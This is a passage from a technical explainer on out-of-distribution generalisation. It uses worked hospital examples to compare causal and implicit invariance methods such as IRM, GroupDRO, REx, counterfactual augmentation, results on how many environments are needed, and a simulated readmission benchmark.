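### Invariant risk minimisation

Subsets are not much use when the features are pixels, since no subset of pixels means "cow". Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues designed with this case in mind, learns a representation Φ instead. Φ is a function that turns the raw input into new features, and a second function w, the classifier, predicts the target from them. IRM has two levels:

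minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w.

The inner level is the constraint. With squared error and a flexible enough w, it means that the expected value of Y given Φ(X) is the same in every environment. The outer level picks the most accurate predictor that satisfies the constraint.

In the two-feature example, a representation that keeps both features fails because the optimal weights are 0.2 and 0.8 at one hospital and 0.5 and 0.5 at the other. A representation that keeps only X₁ passes, with w = 1 at both hospitals, and so does one that discards both features. These are the same two candidates that ICP finds. ICP intersects them and returns no features, but IRM chooses the more accurate one, which is the causal predictor.

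The two-level problem is hard to solve because checking each constraint is an optimisation problem of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

Here Φ is the whole predictor, and w is a number that multiplies its output. If scaling the output up or down slightly would reduce the error in an environment, the slope of that error with respect to w is not zero, and training adds a penalty. The developer chooses λ to balance the penalty against accuracy.

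For the pooled predictor, with weights of 0.38 and 0.62, the slope is about −1.14 at the hospital with v = 1 and +1.14 at the other. Larger outputs would reduce the error at the first hospital, and smaller ones would reduce it at the second. These slopes give a penalty of about 2.6λ. The causal predictor has zero slope at both hospitals and so no penalty, but its errors add up to 8, compared with 3.1 for the pooled predictor. It therefore has the better total score only if λ is above about 1.9. A very large λ brings the solution close to the causal predictor, but the problem is not convex, so the result can depend on where training starts.

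IRM does not require a graph over the recorded variables, but it still needs environment labels, and it assumes that the average value of the target given its causes is the same in every environment. The target's noise can vary between environments, and the causes may even be hidden by a linear scrambling of the inputs. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) applies the same principle to learning reward functions, in the hope that they will work in settings that are not mixtures of the training settings.

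### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) is simpler. It minimises the largest loss over a set of groups:

minimise max Rₑ(f), taken over the groups e in the training data.

If the groups are the two hospitals, any predictor that uses X₂ has a larger error at the noisier one. GroupDRO therefore minimizes the error at that hospital, which gives X₂ a weight of 0.5. The error is then 2 at the noisier hospital and 1.25 at the other, compared with 2.11 and 0.97 for pooled ERM.

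This is a good solution if the new environment is a mixture of the old ones, such as a clinic that takes some patients from each hospital. The risk in a mixture is an average of the risks in its parts, so it can't exceed the largest of them. But GroupDRO isn't intended to identify the causal model, as Wang and colleagues say. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that robust training of this kind amounts, under mild conditions, to minimising a weighted average of the environments' errors. In the example, any such average behaves like a single hospital with v between 1 and 4, so the weight on X₂ is always between 0.5 and 0.8, never zero.

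Its protection can reach much further if the developer chooses the groups well. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) form one group for each combination of the label and an attribute they suspect is spurious. In the photographs of cows from two countries, 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in the other, so grouping by country only covers mixtures with shares between 80% and 90%. With separate groups for cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, the mixtures cover every share from 0% to 100%, and a classifier that relies on the ground does badly on cows on sand. The extra protection comes from causal knowledge, since someone had to know that the background was suspect and label it in every training photograph.

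Sagawa and colleagues also found that GroupDRO can fail with large neural networks. A network that fits every training example perfectly has zero loss in every group, so it minimises the worst group's loss whatever features it uses. On photographs of celebrities, ERM and GroupDRO both reached only 41% accuracy on the worst group in the test data. GroupDRO reached 87% once the researchers added a strong penalty on large weights, which stopped the network from fitting the training data perfectly. IRMv1 and methods that equalise risks have the same weakness, because their penalties are zero when every training loss is zero.

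### Risk extrapolation

Risk extrapolation (REx) extends GroupDRO beyond mixtures. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, assume that the training environments show the directions in which future environments will differ, but that future differences may be larger. The minimax version, MM-REx, is

minimise max Σₑ λₑRₑ(f), taken over weights λₑ that add up to 1 and are each at least λ_min.

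With λ_min = 0, the weighted sums are ordinary weighted averages, and the method is GroupDRO. A negative λ_min lets the method subtract some environments' risks. With λ_min = −1, the worst case in the two-hospital example puts a weight of 2 on the noisier hospital and −1 on the other. Since 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7, the result is the same as training at an unobserved hospital with v = 7. The weight on X₂ falls to 4/11, or about 0.36. A lower λ_min protects against still noisier symptoms.

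In the limit, the method requires all the training risks to be equal. Krueger and colleagues found it simpler and more stable to penalise differences between risks directly, in a version called V-REx:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(f) + β · (variance of the risks Rₑ(f) across environments).

If X₂ has weight b, the two hospitals' risks differ by 3b², so they are equal only when b = 0. When β = 0, the method is the same as ERM on the pooled data. At β = 100, the weight on X₂ is about 0.22, and it approaches zero as β grows.

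Wang and colleagues' method also puts negative weights on some environments' losses, and it recovers the causes without testing every subset. The resulting optimization problem is not convex, but they prove that ordinary gradient methods reach the causal solution if the environments differ through varied enough additive changes to the features.

The table gives the squared errors of the methods on the two training hospitals and on a new one with v = 25.

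| Method | Weight on X₂ | v = 1 | v = 4 | v = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 0.62 | 0.97 | 2.11 | 10.06 |
| GroupDRO | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 7.25 |
| MM-REx with λ_min = −1 | 0.36 | 1.75 | 2.15 | 4.93 |
| Strict invariance (IRM, or REx in the limit) | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Strict invariance has the lowest error of the four methods at v = 25, but its error at the training hospitals is much larger than that of the other three. It has lower error than pooled ERM only when v exceeds 9, than GroupDRO only when v exceeds 12, and than this version of MM-REx only when v exceeds 18. Kostin and colleagues write that plain ERM often beats invariance methods on realistic benchmarks both because invariance methods predict weakly and because the training environments often don't determine which features are invariant.

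### When the target's own noise varies

The example so far has favored IRM and REx because only the symptom's noise changed. Arjovsky and colleagues use a version in which the symptom's noise M always has variance 1, while X₁ and N both have variance σ², which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The target is therefore inherently harder to predict from its cause in the second environment.

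ICP now rejects every subset, because it requires the errors to have the same distribution in both environments, and even the regression on X₁ has an error variance of 10 in one and 20 in the other. IRM still returns the causal predictor, because the best weight on X₁ alone is 1 in both environments. GroupDRO trains for the environment with σ² = 20 and gives X₂ a weight of 20/21.

REx does worst. The causal predictor's risks differ between the environments (10 and 20), so REx penalises it heavily. The only linear predictor with equal risks ignores X₁ and predicts Y = X₂, with an error of 1 in both environments. REx at full strength therefore relies entirely on the symptom, even more than pooled ERM does. If the symptom's noise later rises to 25, so does the error. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that REx performs poorly when the target's noise varies between environments, and their theorems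 assume that the causal predictor's expected error is the same for every input.

REx has an advantage over IRM when the mix of inputs changes but the relation between the inputs and the target does not. Suppose one hospital sees mostly young patients and another mostly old ones, and the model is too simple to fit both groups well. IRM's constraint has nothing to remove, because the relation between the full set of features and the target is already the same in both hospitals. REx pushes the model to fit both hospitals equally well, which helps if a third hospital has a different mix of ages. But REx doesn't distinguish a group that the model underfits from one that is hard to predict, so it may make predictions worse for everyone.

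### Counterfactual data augmentation

A developer who knows that a feature is spurious can also create the missing variation. In counterfactual data augmentation, the developer copies a training example, changes something that should not affect the label, and keeps the label. For example, a photograph of a cow on grass becomes a photograph of the same cow on sand. With text, an editor can instead change something that should affect the label, such as by rewriting a favourable film review as an unfavourable one with as few edits as possible, and change the label to match.

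Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, explain why this should help. In their model, an image depends on core factors, which determine the label, and non-core factors such as the background. Environments differ in how the two kinds of factors go together. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model is optimal in a new environment if it meets three conditions:

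- it makes the same prediction for any two images with the same core factors
- it has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution
- every core factor in the new environment also occurred in training

The last condition means that no amount of new backgrounds will teach a model about an animal it has never seen.

In the two-feature example, suppose the developer has data only from the hospital with v = 1, and X₁ has variance 4. For each patient, the developer adds a copy with the same X₁ and Y but with X₂ drawn at random from another patient. Ordinary regression on the doubled data gives X₂ a weight of 0.25, down from 0.8. The weight stays above zero because half of the records still contain the original relation. To bring it to zero, the developer can train on the copies alone, or add a penalty whenever a patient and the copy get different predictions.

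Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, use a penalty of this kind. They treat inputs with the same causal features, such as several photographs of one person, as belonging to the same object, and penalise differences between the representations of the same object in different environments. If nobody has recorded which inputs belong to the same object, their algorithm starts with random pairs from the same class. It learns a representation that brings the pairs together, uses it to choose better pairs, and repeats. On two image datasets with known true matches, about half of the true matches were among the ten inputs the algorithm placed closest to a given input.

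Mahajan and colleagues also show how easily a method can enforce the wrong invariance. Many methods require the representation to have the same distribution in every environment, or the same distribution within each class. In their counterexample, the stable feature is c, and an image-like input consists of x₁ = c + α and x₂ = α, where α is 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 0 in the test environment. They choose the distributions of c so that x₁ has the same distribution within each class in both training environments. A classifier based on x₁ is then perfectly accurate in training but only 62.5% accurate in the test. A classifier based on x₁ − x₂, which equals c, is perfectly accurate in both, but this representation violates the requirement because the distribution of c within each class differs between environments. The distribution of the target given the features should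 stay constant, while the distribution of the features may vary.

Augmentation needs no environment labels, but every edit relies on a causal assumption. Replacing X₂, for example, assumes that X₂ does not cause Y. A developer who mistook X₁ for the spurious feature and shuffled it instead would train the model to ignore the cause. Mahajan and colleagues prove that different choices of causal features can fit the same observations equally well, even when the objects are known, so a developer cannot identify the right choice from the data alone.

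### What environment labels assume

Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling data from different sources, a routine step in machine learning, destroys the information about which relations are stable. Splitting the shuffled data at random does not restore it, because the random halves have the same distribution and every relation looks stable across them. ICP then returns no variables, and IRM and REx behave like ERM.

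Splitting the data by a recorded variable creates differences between the parts, but not every variable is safe to use. Peters and colleagues show that a split is safe if it depends only on something the target does not affect, such as a measurement taken earlier, because the distribution of the target given its causes is then the same in each part. Merging environments is also safe, but it discards variation, so ICP may identify fewer causes.

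If the split into environments depends on the target, or on something the target affects, the causal relation can look unstable. Suppose a specialist hospital takes the patients with X₂ above average, and a general hospital takes the rest. In the two-feature example with v = 1, normally distributed variables and a variance of 4 for X₁, the causal predictor is on average 1.06 too low at the specialist hospital and 1.06 too high at the general one. The specialist hospital's patients are there because their symptoms are severe, and such patients tend to be sicker than their X₁ suggests. An invariance method would reject the causal predictor, although the disease mechanism is the same for everybody. So before using hospital names as environment labels, a developer should ask how patients end up at each hospital.

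### When the labels are missing

If the data has no environment labels, an algorithm can try to infer the environments, usually by looking for a split in which some relation changes. But the two-feature example shows that the same data can support contradictory splits, as with unlabelled patients from a single hospital.

| Split the patients by | What differs between the parts | What REx keeps |
|---|---|---|
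| How far X₂ is from Y | The symptom's noise M | The cause X₁ |
| How far X₁ is from Y | The target's noise N | The symptom X₂ |

Both splits use the same records, and each makes one feature look reliable and the other unreliable. Only someone who already suspects the symptom knows that the top row is the right one. Some algorithms replace this suspicion with a rule, which is to train an ordinary model and then look for a split in which the features it relies on become unreliable. This works if the ordinary model relies on a spurious feature, as it does here, where X₂ has a weight of 0.8. If the cause is the stronger predictor, the same rule will lead the method to reject the cause.

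In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) take a different approach, which doesn't require anyone to specify how the environments differ. They assume that the target equals a causal function of the features plus noise, and that the size of the noise doesn't depend on the function's value. The causal predictor should then be equally accurate for patients with low and high predictions. To check a candidate predictor, the method ranks the patients by their predicted values and forms a synthetic environment from everyone below a threshold. It compares the mean squared error in that environment with the overall error, repeats this for every threshold, and adds a penalty for the differences to the ordinary training error.

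Many predictors can pass this check, so Yang and colleagues need a further condition to prove that the most accurate one is causal. In the two-feature example, if all variables are normally distributed, the errors of ordinary least squares are independent of its predictions. The ordinary predictor then passes the check, and since it also has the lowest training error, the method keeps the weight of 0.8 on the symptom. Yang and colleagues note that their starting assumption about the target's mechanism can't be tested with data from one environment. If several labelled environments are available, they can apply their penalty within each one and combine it with a method that compares environments. In most settings of an experiment on gene-perturbation data, this combination had the lowest worst-case error of the methods they tried.

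## How many environments are needed, and what does the model then learn?

A relation can be the same at all the training hospitals by coincidence, and a method that builds its own features can find more such relations. ICP only chooses among the recorded columns, while IRM can combine them in infinitely many ways, so IRM may need many more environments.

### A coincidence that IRM accepts

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments IRM needs in a simple model of classification. The label Y is +1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment. Each feature has an average proportional to Y, plus normally distributed noise. The constant of proportionality is the same in every environment for invariant features, but varies between environments for spurious ones. The learner sees only a mixture of the features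 and has unlimited data from each training environment.

Suppose the mixture is linear, and there are E training environments and d spurious features.

- If E > d, every linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint and has any predictive use ignores the spurious features. IRM then finds the best invariant predictor. The proof excludes degenerate cases, such as two identical environments.
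- If E ≤ d, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features and has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor, so IRM prefers it. Here the proof assumes that the averages of the spurious features are linearly independent across environments.

In this example, there are two spurious features, symptoms A and B, and two training hospitals. Each symptom has a noise variance of 1. The table gives the averages for patients with the disease, and healthy patients have the same averages with the opposite sign. The last column is the best weight on A + B in the log-odds of disease, which is twice the average of A + B, divided by the variance of A + B.

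| | Average of A | Average of B | Average of A + B | Best weight on A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Hospital 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| New hospital | −1 | −2 | −3 | −3 |

Symptoms A and B each behave differently at the two training hospitals, but their sum behaves the same at both, so a representation that keeps A + B passes IRM's test. Suppose there is also one invariant feature, with average Y and variance 1. A model that uses only this feature is right 84% of the time at every hospital. Adding A + B raises accuracy at the training hospitals to 99%, so IRM adds it, but accuracy at the new hospital then falls to 7%.

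Even A + B alone would reach 98% in training. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that when the spurious signal is strong enough, a predictor built only from spurious features can satisfy the constraint and beat the best invariant predictor in training.

A third training hospital where both symptoms average 1 would expose the coincidence, because the best weight on A + B would be 2 there. Two spurious features therefore need three hospitals, and a thousand would need 1,001. Arjovsky and colleagues had already given a number of environments that is enough in the linear case, but had not shown that IRM fails with fewer. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far fewer environments than spurious features.

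### When the features are nonlinear

With nonlinear representations, counting environments no longer helps. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor by placing a ball around each training environment's average spurious features, large enough to hold nearly all of that environment's data. The predictor uses only the invariant features inside the balls, but outside them it uses all the features, as ERM would.

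With 1,000 spurious features and suitably sized balls, this predictor differs from the best invariant one on at most about one training example in 37 trillion, so its IRM penalty is close to zero. But if the new environment is far enough from all the training environments, nearly every new patient falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, it is wrong at least about 97.5% of the time.

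Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM has no fundamental advantage over ERM in this setting. ERM already does well in environments close to the training ones, and IRM's objective does not prevent failure in distant ones. They extend the result to similar objectives, including REx's risk-variance penalty. However, the proof shows only that the objective cannot rule out such a contrived predictor, not that ordinary training would find it.

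### The practical penalty checks too little

IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, only checks whether rescaling the predictor's whole output would reduce the error in some environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that a predictor can pass this check while relying on a spurious feature.

One example is a two-bit version of Colored MNIST, a test in which the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label in training but is misleading at test time. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The digit's shape, X₁, matches Y 90% of the time in every environment. The colour, X₂, matches Y 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

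By symmetry, two numbers describe the predictor. Let a be its output in the direction of X₁ when shape and colour agree, and b the same output when they disagree. The penalty is zero in both training environments only if a = b or a + b = 1.25. Setting a = b ignores colour and leads to the invariant predictor, a = b = 0.8. But a + b = 1.25 allows a = 0.96 and b = 0.29, which relies on colour. That predictor is overconfident when shape and colour agree and underconfident when they disagree. Scaling changes both outputs together, so the two errors cancel and the penalty is still zero.

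The table gives each predictor's loss, which is half the mean squared error.

| Predictor | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM as originally defined | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 does worse than ERM in the test environment, and a larger penalty makes it rely on colour more. More training environments don't help if colour matches the label more than 72% of the time in all of them. Two environments are enough to determine which predictors have zero penalty, and IRMv1 picks the wrong one because it has the lowest training loss.

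The damage in this example is to the model's confidence. Shape is the stronger signal, so the first three predictors make the same yes-or-no decisions and are right 90% of the time in the test. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images with these proportions, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. But in the original Colored MNIST, where colour is the stronger signal in training, IRMv1 clearly beat ERM.

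Kamath and colleagues also show when a few environments are enough for IRM as originally defined. Suppose the inputs take finitely many values, and the environments vary with some parameter so smoothly that their behaviour over a small range determines it everywhere (an "analytic" variation). Then almost any two environments are enough to identify all the invariant predictors. If the variation is merely continuous, IRM can go wrong even with infinitely many environments, because the pattern may change outside the range they cover. This is consistent with the linear theorem because finitely many input values can be grouped in only finitely many ways, so a method can't tune a representation to fit the training environments, as it could with A + B.

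### How many samples?

The results so far assume unlimited data. In a finite sample, no relation is exactly the same at two hospitals. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which IRM succeeds and changed the probabilities by at most half a percentage point. Only the predictor that always outputs zero then satisfied the strict form of the IRMv1 constraint. A moderate penalty allows for such noise, but nobody has a principled way to choose its size.

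*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how much data IRM and ERM need. If the mix of patients changes but the relation between the target and all the features does not, both methods approach the same predictor. With a million candidate models and 95% confidence, the sample size that guarantees a given accuracy is only about 4% larger for IRM than for ERM, provided IRM's constraint allows enough slack.

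When some features are effects of the target or share a hidden cause with it, ERM stays biased however much data it has. Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM can get as close as desired to the invariant predictor for linear and polynomial models, but halving the distance takes sixteen times as much data in their bound. The number of environments needed also grows like nᵖ for a polynomial of degree p in n features, so ten features and a cubic relation require on the order of a thousand environments.

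They tested this on variants of Colored MNIST with two training environments and 1,000 to 60,000 images. IRM and ERM performed similarly when only the mix of images changed. IRM did better when colour was an effect of the label or shared a cause with it. With a shared cause, though, IRM's error was still 45%, barely better than guessing, while ERM's was 70%.

*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) describes earlier theory in which more training environments help, and a few are enough if they differ sufficiently. The paper itself claims that the number of samples needed per environment falls in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of environments, down to a floor. This formula remains unproven because the proof assumes that one shared model fits the training data at least as well as a separate best model for each environment, when in fact the separate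 models fit at least as well as the shared one.

A companion paper, *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026), derives an error bound for training that penalizes complex models. When data are scarce, a stronger penalty tightens one part of the bound. Another part depends on the distance between the training environments and the new one, which training can't reduce. This distance ranges from 0 to 0.83 on the paper's scale. Once it averages more than about 0.35, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss and so provides no guarantee.

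### Finding an invariant set can be hard even when one exists

Computation is a separate obstacle. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that deciding whether any useful linear invariant predictor exists is NP-hard, even with two environments. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do this for every dataset in time that grows only polynomially with the number of features. A similar result holds even when the data determine the right feature set uniquely, so the difficulty doesn't come from ambiguity.

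NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so the problem can be much easier for particular kinds of data, such as those that suit the gradient method of Wang and colleagues.

### Two auxiliary environments can reveal the whole graph

Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle*, prove a much more favourable result. A base environment and two auxiliary ones are enough to identify the entire causal graph, however many variables it has and even if the mechanisms are nonlinear. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) contains a similar theorem. The main assumptions of Montagna and Locatello are:

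- The data include every variable in the graph, and there are no hidden common causes or cycles.
- The mechanisms are the same in all three environments, and only the distributions of the noise terms differ.
- Every variable's noise changes between environments, and the changes do not line up in a special way.
- The values of the variables determine the values of the noise terms.

They also assume that variables are independent only where the graph implies it.

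In a two-variable example, X₁ = S₁ and X₂ = X₁ + S₂, where S₁ and S₂ are independent, normally distributed noise terms. A single dataset is not enough to tell whether X₁ causes X₂ or X₂ causes X₁. The variances of S₁ and S₂ are 1 and 1 in the base environment, 2 and 4 in the first auxiliary environment, and 4 and 2 in the second.

For each environment, we compute how fast the data's log density changes as one variable changes. We then subtract each auxiliary environment's rate from the base environment's rate.

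| Variable | Base minus first auxiliary | Base minus second auxiliary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | −0.5 S₁ + 0.75 S₂ | −0.75 S₁ + 0.5 S₂ | Varies with both noise terms |
| X₂ | −0.75 S₂ | −0.5 S₂ | Always 1.5 |

Only the ratio for X₁ depends on the other variable, which identifies X₂ as the effect. In general, if a variable affects no others, the contribution of its mechanism is the same in every environment and cancels from the ratio. What remains depends only on the variable's own noise, so it is independent of all the other variables. The algorithm recovers the causal order by repeatedly finding and removing such a variable. Known methods can then fill in the arrows.

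Montagna and Locatello tested the algorithm on simulated graphs with 3 to 20 variables and 3,000 observations per environment. They scored each estimated order from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). The average score was about 0.1 for 3 variables and 0.3 for 20. Four methods designed for a single environment did no better than random ordering, as expected, because one environment does not provide enough information to determine the order in these data. The researchers present the algorithm as a check on their theory and have not tested it on real data.

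Three environments can thus be enough for a graph of any size, while IRM may need 1,001 to discard 1,000 spurious features. The theorems are compatible because their assumptions differ. Rosenfeld and colleagues keep the distribution of the label and the invariant features fixed across environments, whereas Montagna and Locatello need every noise term to change. Rosenfeld and colleagues also study the solution of one objective, while the graph theorem concerns what one can infer from the full distributions.

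The other difference is that Montagna and Locatello's learner is given the variables. In the hospital example, suppose the developer has A and B in separate columns. The best weights on them are 4 and 2 at the first hospital and 2 and 4 at the second, so every subset of columns that includes a symptom fails the invariance test. The invariant feature by itself passes, so two hospitals are enough. The coincidence causes an error only if the method can replace A and B with their sum. Knowing which quantities to treat as variables is itself causal knowledge, and here it reduces the number of environments needed by one.

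### Must a model that copes with every shift have learned the causes?

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) assume that a model already copes with a large family of shifts and prove what it must have learned. They measure performance by regret, the amount by which a decision rule falls short of the best possible rule in the same environment.

The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable's value in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as setting it to a constant or adding 2 to it. The family includes every random mixture of these interventions on all the variables, observed or hidden. The model learns which shift has occurred and may respond to it.

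For almost all decision tasks that meet two conditions given below, the theorem has an exact and an approximate form:

- If the model makes the best decision under every shift, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that influence the outcome.
- If its regret is at most δ under every shift, its decisions determine an approximate causal model. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak arrows may be missing.

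The converse also holds: an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions under these shifts.

The proof recovers probabilities from the points at which the model's decision changes. Suppose X is an exposure, Y is a disease, and the model scores 1 for guessing Y correctly and 0 otherwise. Neither variable is an input to the model. An outsider wants to know p, the chance of disease when someone sets X = 0. The outsider gives the model a description of an intervention that sets X = 0 with probability q and otherwise gives the patient the disease. The chance of disease is then qp + (1 − q).

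If p is below one half, the best guess is "healthy" when q is close to 1 and "diseased" when q is close to 0. The best guess switches when the chance of disease is one half, at q = 1/(2(1 − p)). If a model switches at q = 0.625, we can infer that p = 0.2. Repeating the procedure with X = 1 might give a switch at 0.833, which implies a 40% chance of disease. The two chances differ, so X affects Y.

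If the model is allowed a regret of up to 0.05, it may switch a little early or late, so the outsider can only place the first chance between 0.16 and 0.24 and the second between 0.37 and 0.43. These ranges don't overlap, so the outsider can still detect the arrow. If X changed the chance of disease by only two percentage points, the outsider might not be able to detect it.

### What the theorem assumes

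The theorem shows that an outsider could reconstruct a causal graph by observing the model's decisions under enough interventions, even if the model has no such graph inside it. In this sense, the model's behaviour contains the same information as a causal model.

Richens and Everitt's theorem also requires robustness to far more shifts than any collection of hospitals provides. A model that has worked at five hospitals hasn't been tested under interventions on every measured variable, let alone the hidden ones. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to a smaller set of shifts to reveal part of the causal model, but their theorem does not cover that case.

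Low regret is a stricter standard than a small worst-case risk. In the earlier example with X₁ → Y → X₂, the causal predictor can have the smallest worst-case risk but a regret of 4 − 0.8 = 3.2 at the hospital with v = 1. The theorem therefore applies to models that adjust to each new environment, not to this causal predictor or the fixed invariant predictors that IRM looks for.

The task must satisfy two conditions. The best decision must depend on the distribution of the variables, and the decision must not affect the variables that determine the outcome. Ordinary prediction satisfies the second condition, but choosing a robot's actions usually does not. The phrase "almost all" also excludes finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of an outcome but never the best decision.

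Later work addresses some of these limits. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites an extension to tasks in which decisions do affect the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens, Everitt and two colleagues, extends the argument to agents that pursue goals over several steps. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) develops related theorems for decisions under uncertainty.

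### What remains of the contrast

The theorem blurs the distinction between explicit and implicit methods, because a developer who leaves out the graph still needs the information it would have contained. If the training data fit both X → Y and Y → X, no algorithm can guarantee low regret under every shift in X and Y without further assumptions. An explicit method gets the direction from an expert, whereas an implicit method has to get it from the data, for instance from environments like those of Montagna and Locatello, or from assumptions built into the learning method.

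A causal graph is still much easier to inspect when it is written down, because reconstructing it from a trained model's behaviour requires testing the model under a great many interventions.

In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) separate the value of the graph from that of varied data. They trained models to predict what happens next in simple multiplayer games. Expert players rarely vary their actions, so a model can confuse the rules of the game with the players' habits. To add variety, the researchers replaced a share σ of the experts' actions with random ones. Some models also used a causal graph, estimated from the same data, to limit which variables could influence which.

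Across 1,240 trained models, those with better graphs made better predictions when the players' behaviour changed. This link disappeared among models with the same σ (the randomness of the players' actions), because more randomness improved both the graph and the predictions. A model without a graph generally predicted as well as one with a graph when both were trained on the same data. The graph helped only when players could not see the whole game or when the layout was new. Models given a corrupted graph did worse than models with no graph.

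## Which does better when both are tested on the same unseen hospital?

Binkyte and colleagues compared an explicit and an implicit method on simulated hospital readmissions, where they knew the true causes because they had written the equations. The implicit method predicted better at a hospital that was in neither method's training data, while the explicit method did better on four other measures. But the two methods had different training data, and the new hospital violated an assumption behind the theory of causal predictors.

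### The simulated hospitals

The task is to predict whether a patient will return within 30 days of discharge. The simulation has 6,000 patients and six variables.

| Variable | Meaning | Direct causes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Age group | None |
| X₁ | Laboratory measurements | A |
| Z | Type of insurance | A |
| E | Hospital | None |
| X₂ | Measurement artifact, such as a mark left by the imaging equipment | E |
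| Y | Readmission | A, X₁, Z and E |

X₂ has no effect on readmission. It predicts readmission only because both depend on the hospital.

The arrow from E to Y stands for real policy differences, such as when a hospital discharges its patients. Each hospital has a number that raises or lowers its patients' risk of readmission.

| Hospital | Use in the robustness test | Average X₂ | Effect of policy on readmission |
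|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Training | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | Training | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | Held out | 3.0 | −0.3 |

In the training hospitals, a higher X₂ goes with a higher risk of readmission. Hospital 2 has the highest X₂ of the three, but its policy lowers the risk.

### Five methods and five scores

Binkyte and colleagues treat the effect of age through laboratory results as legitimate, and its direct effect and its effect through insurance as unfair. They compared:

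- an ordinary model with no special protection
- a privacy method, which adds random noise to every feature
- a fairness method, which leaves out age and penalises predictions that differ between age groups
- an explicit causal model, which uses only X₁ and E, the features selected with the graph
- an implicit method, which trains on six hospitals with GroupDRO (minimising the largest loss in any group) and replaces each patient's insurance type with a random draw for that age group

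The implicit method trains on six hospitals: hospitals 0 and 1, and four synthetic ones numbered 3 to 6. The other methods do not train on the synthetic hospitals.

| Measure | What it captures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | AUC, the chance that a readmitted patient gets a higher predicted risk than one who was not readmitted | AUC |
| Fairness | How much the prediction changes when only Z changes | 1 − change / maximum change |
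| Robustness | Brier score at hospital 2 | 1 − 2 × Brier score |
| Privacy | AUC of an attacker who guesses Z from X₁ and the model's prediction | 2 − 2 × attacker's AUC |
| Explainability | Share of the variation in predictions that comes from X₁ and E | That share |

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for readmission and 0 otherwise. A model that gives every patient a 50% risk has a Brier score of 0.25, and so a robustness score of 0.5.

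Only the robustness score involves an unseen hospital. For that test, Binkyte and colleagues retrained every method without hospital 2. The data for the other four scores include patients from all three hospitals.

### The result

Averaged over five random seeds, the explicit model scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability, and the implicit method scored best on robustness. The ordinary model was competitive on accuracy but scored worst on fairness, robustness and privacy. Binkyte and colleagues published the scores as charts without exact figures, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

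Three of the explicit model's four wins follow from how the scores work. The model doesn't use Z, so changing Z can't change its prediction, which guarantees a perfect fairness score. Its predictions also give the attacker no information about Z beyond what X₁ reveals. Finally, all the variation in its predictions comes from X₁ and E, so its explainability score is exactly 1. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge this last point and say a proper test of explainability would need human subjects.

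The explicit model's higher accuracy is more surprising, because age and insurance affect readmission in this simulation and leaving them out discards useful information. It probably does better because it is the only model that receives E as a feature. The other methods have to infer the hospital from X₂, a noisy measure of it. Binkyte and colleagues defend giving E to the explicit model on the grounds that the graph identifies the hospital's policy as a legitimate influence. But anyone who has hospital labels could add them to an ordinary model without a graph.

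### Why the usual guarantee does not apply

The worst-case theorem for causal predictors assumes that the target's mechanism stays the same, which *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) calls modularity. In the readmission simulation, each hospital's policy is part of the equation for readmission, so moving to hospital 2 changes the target's mechanism.

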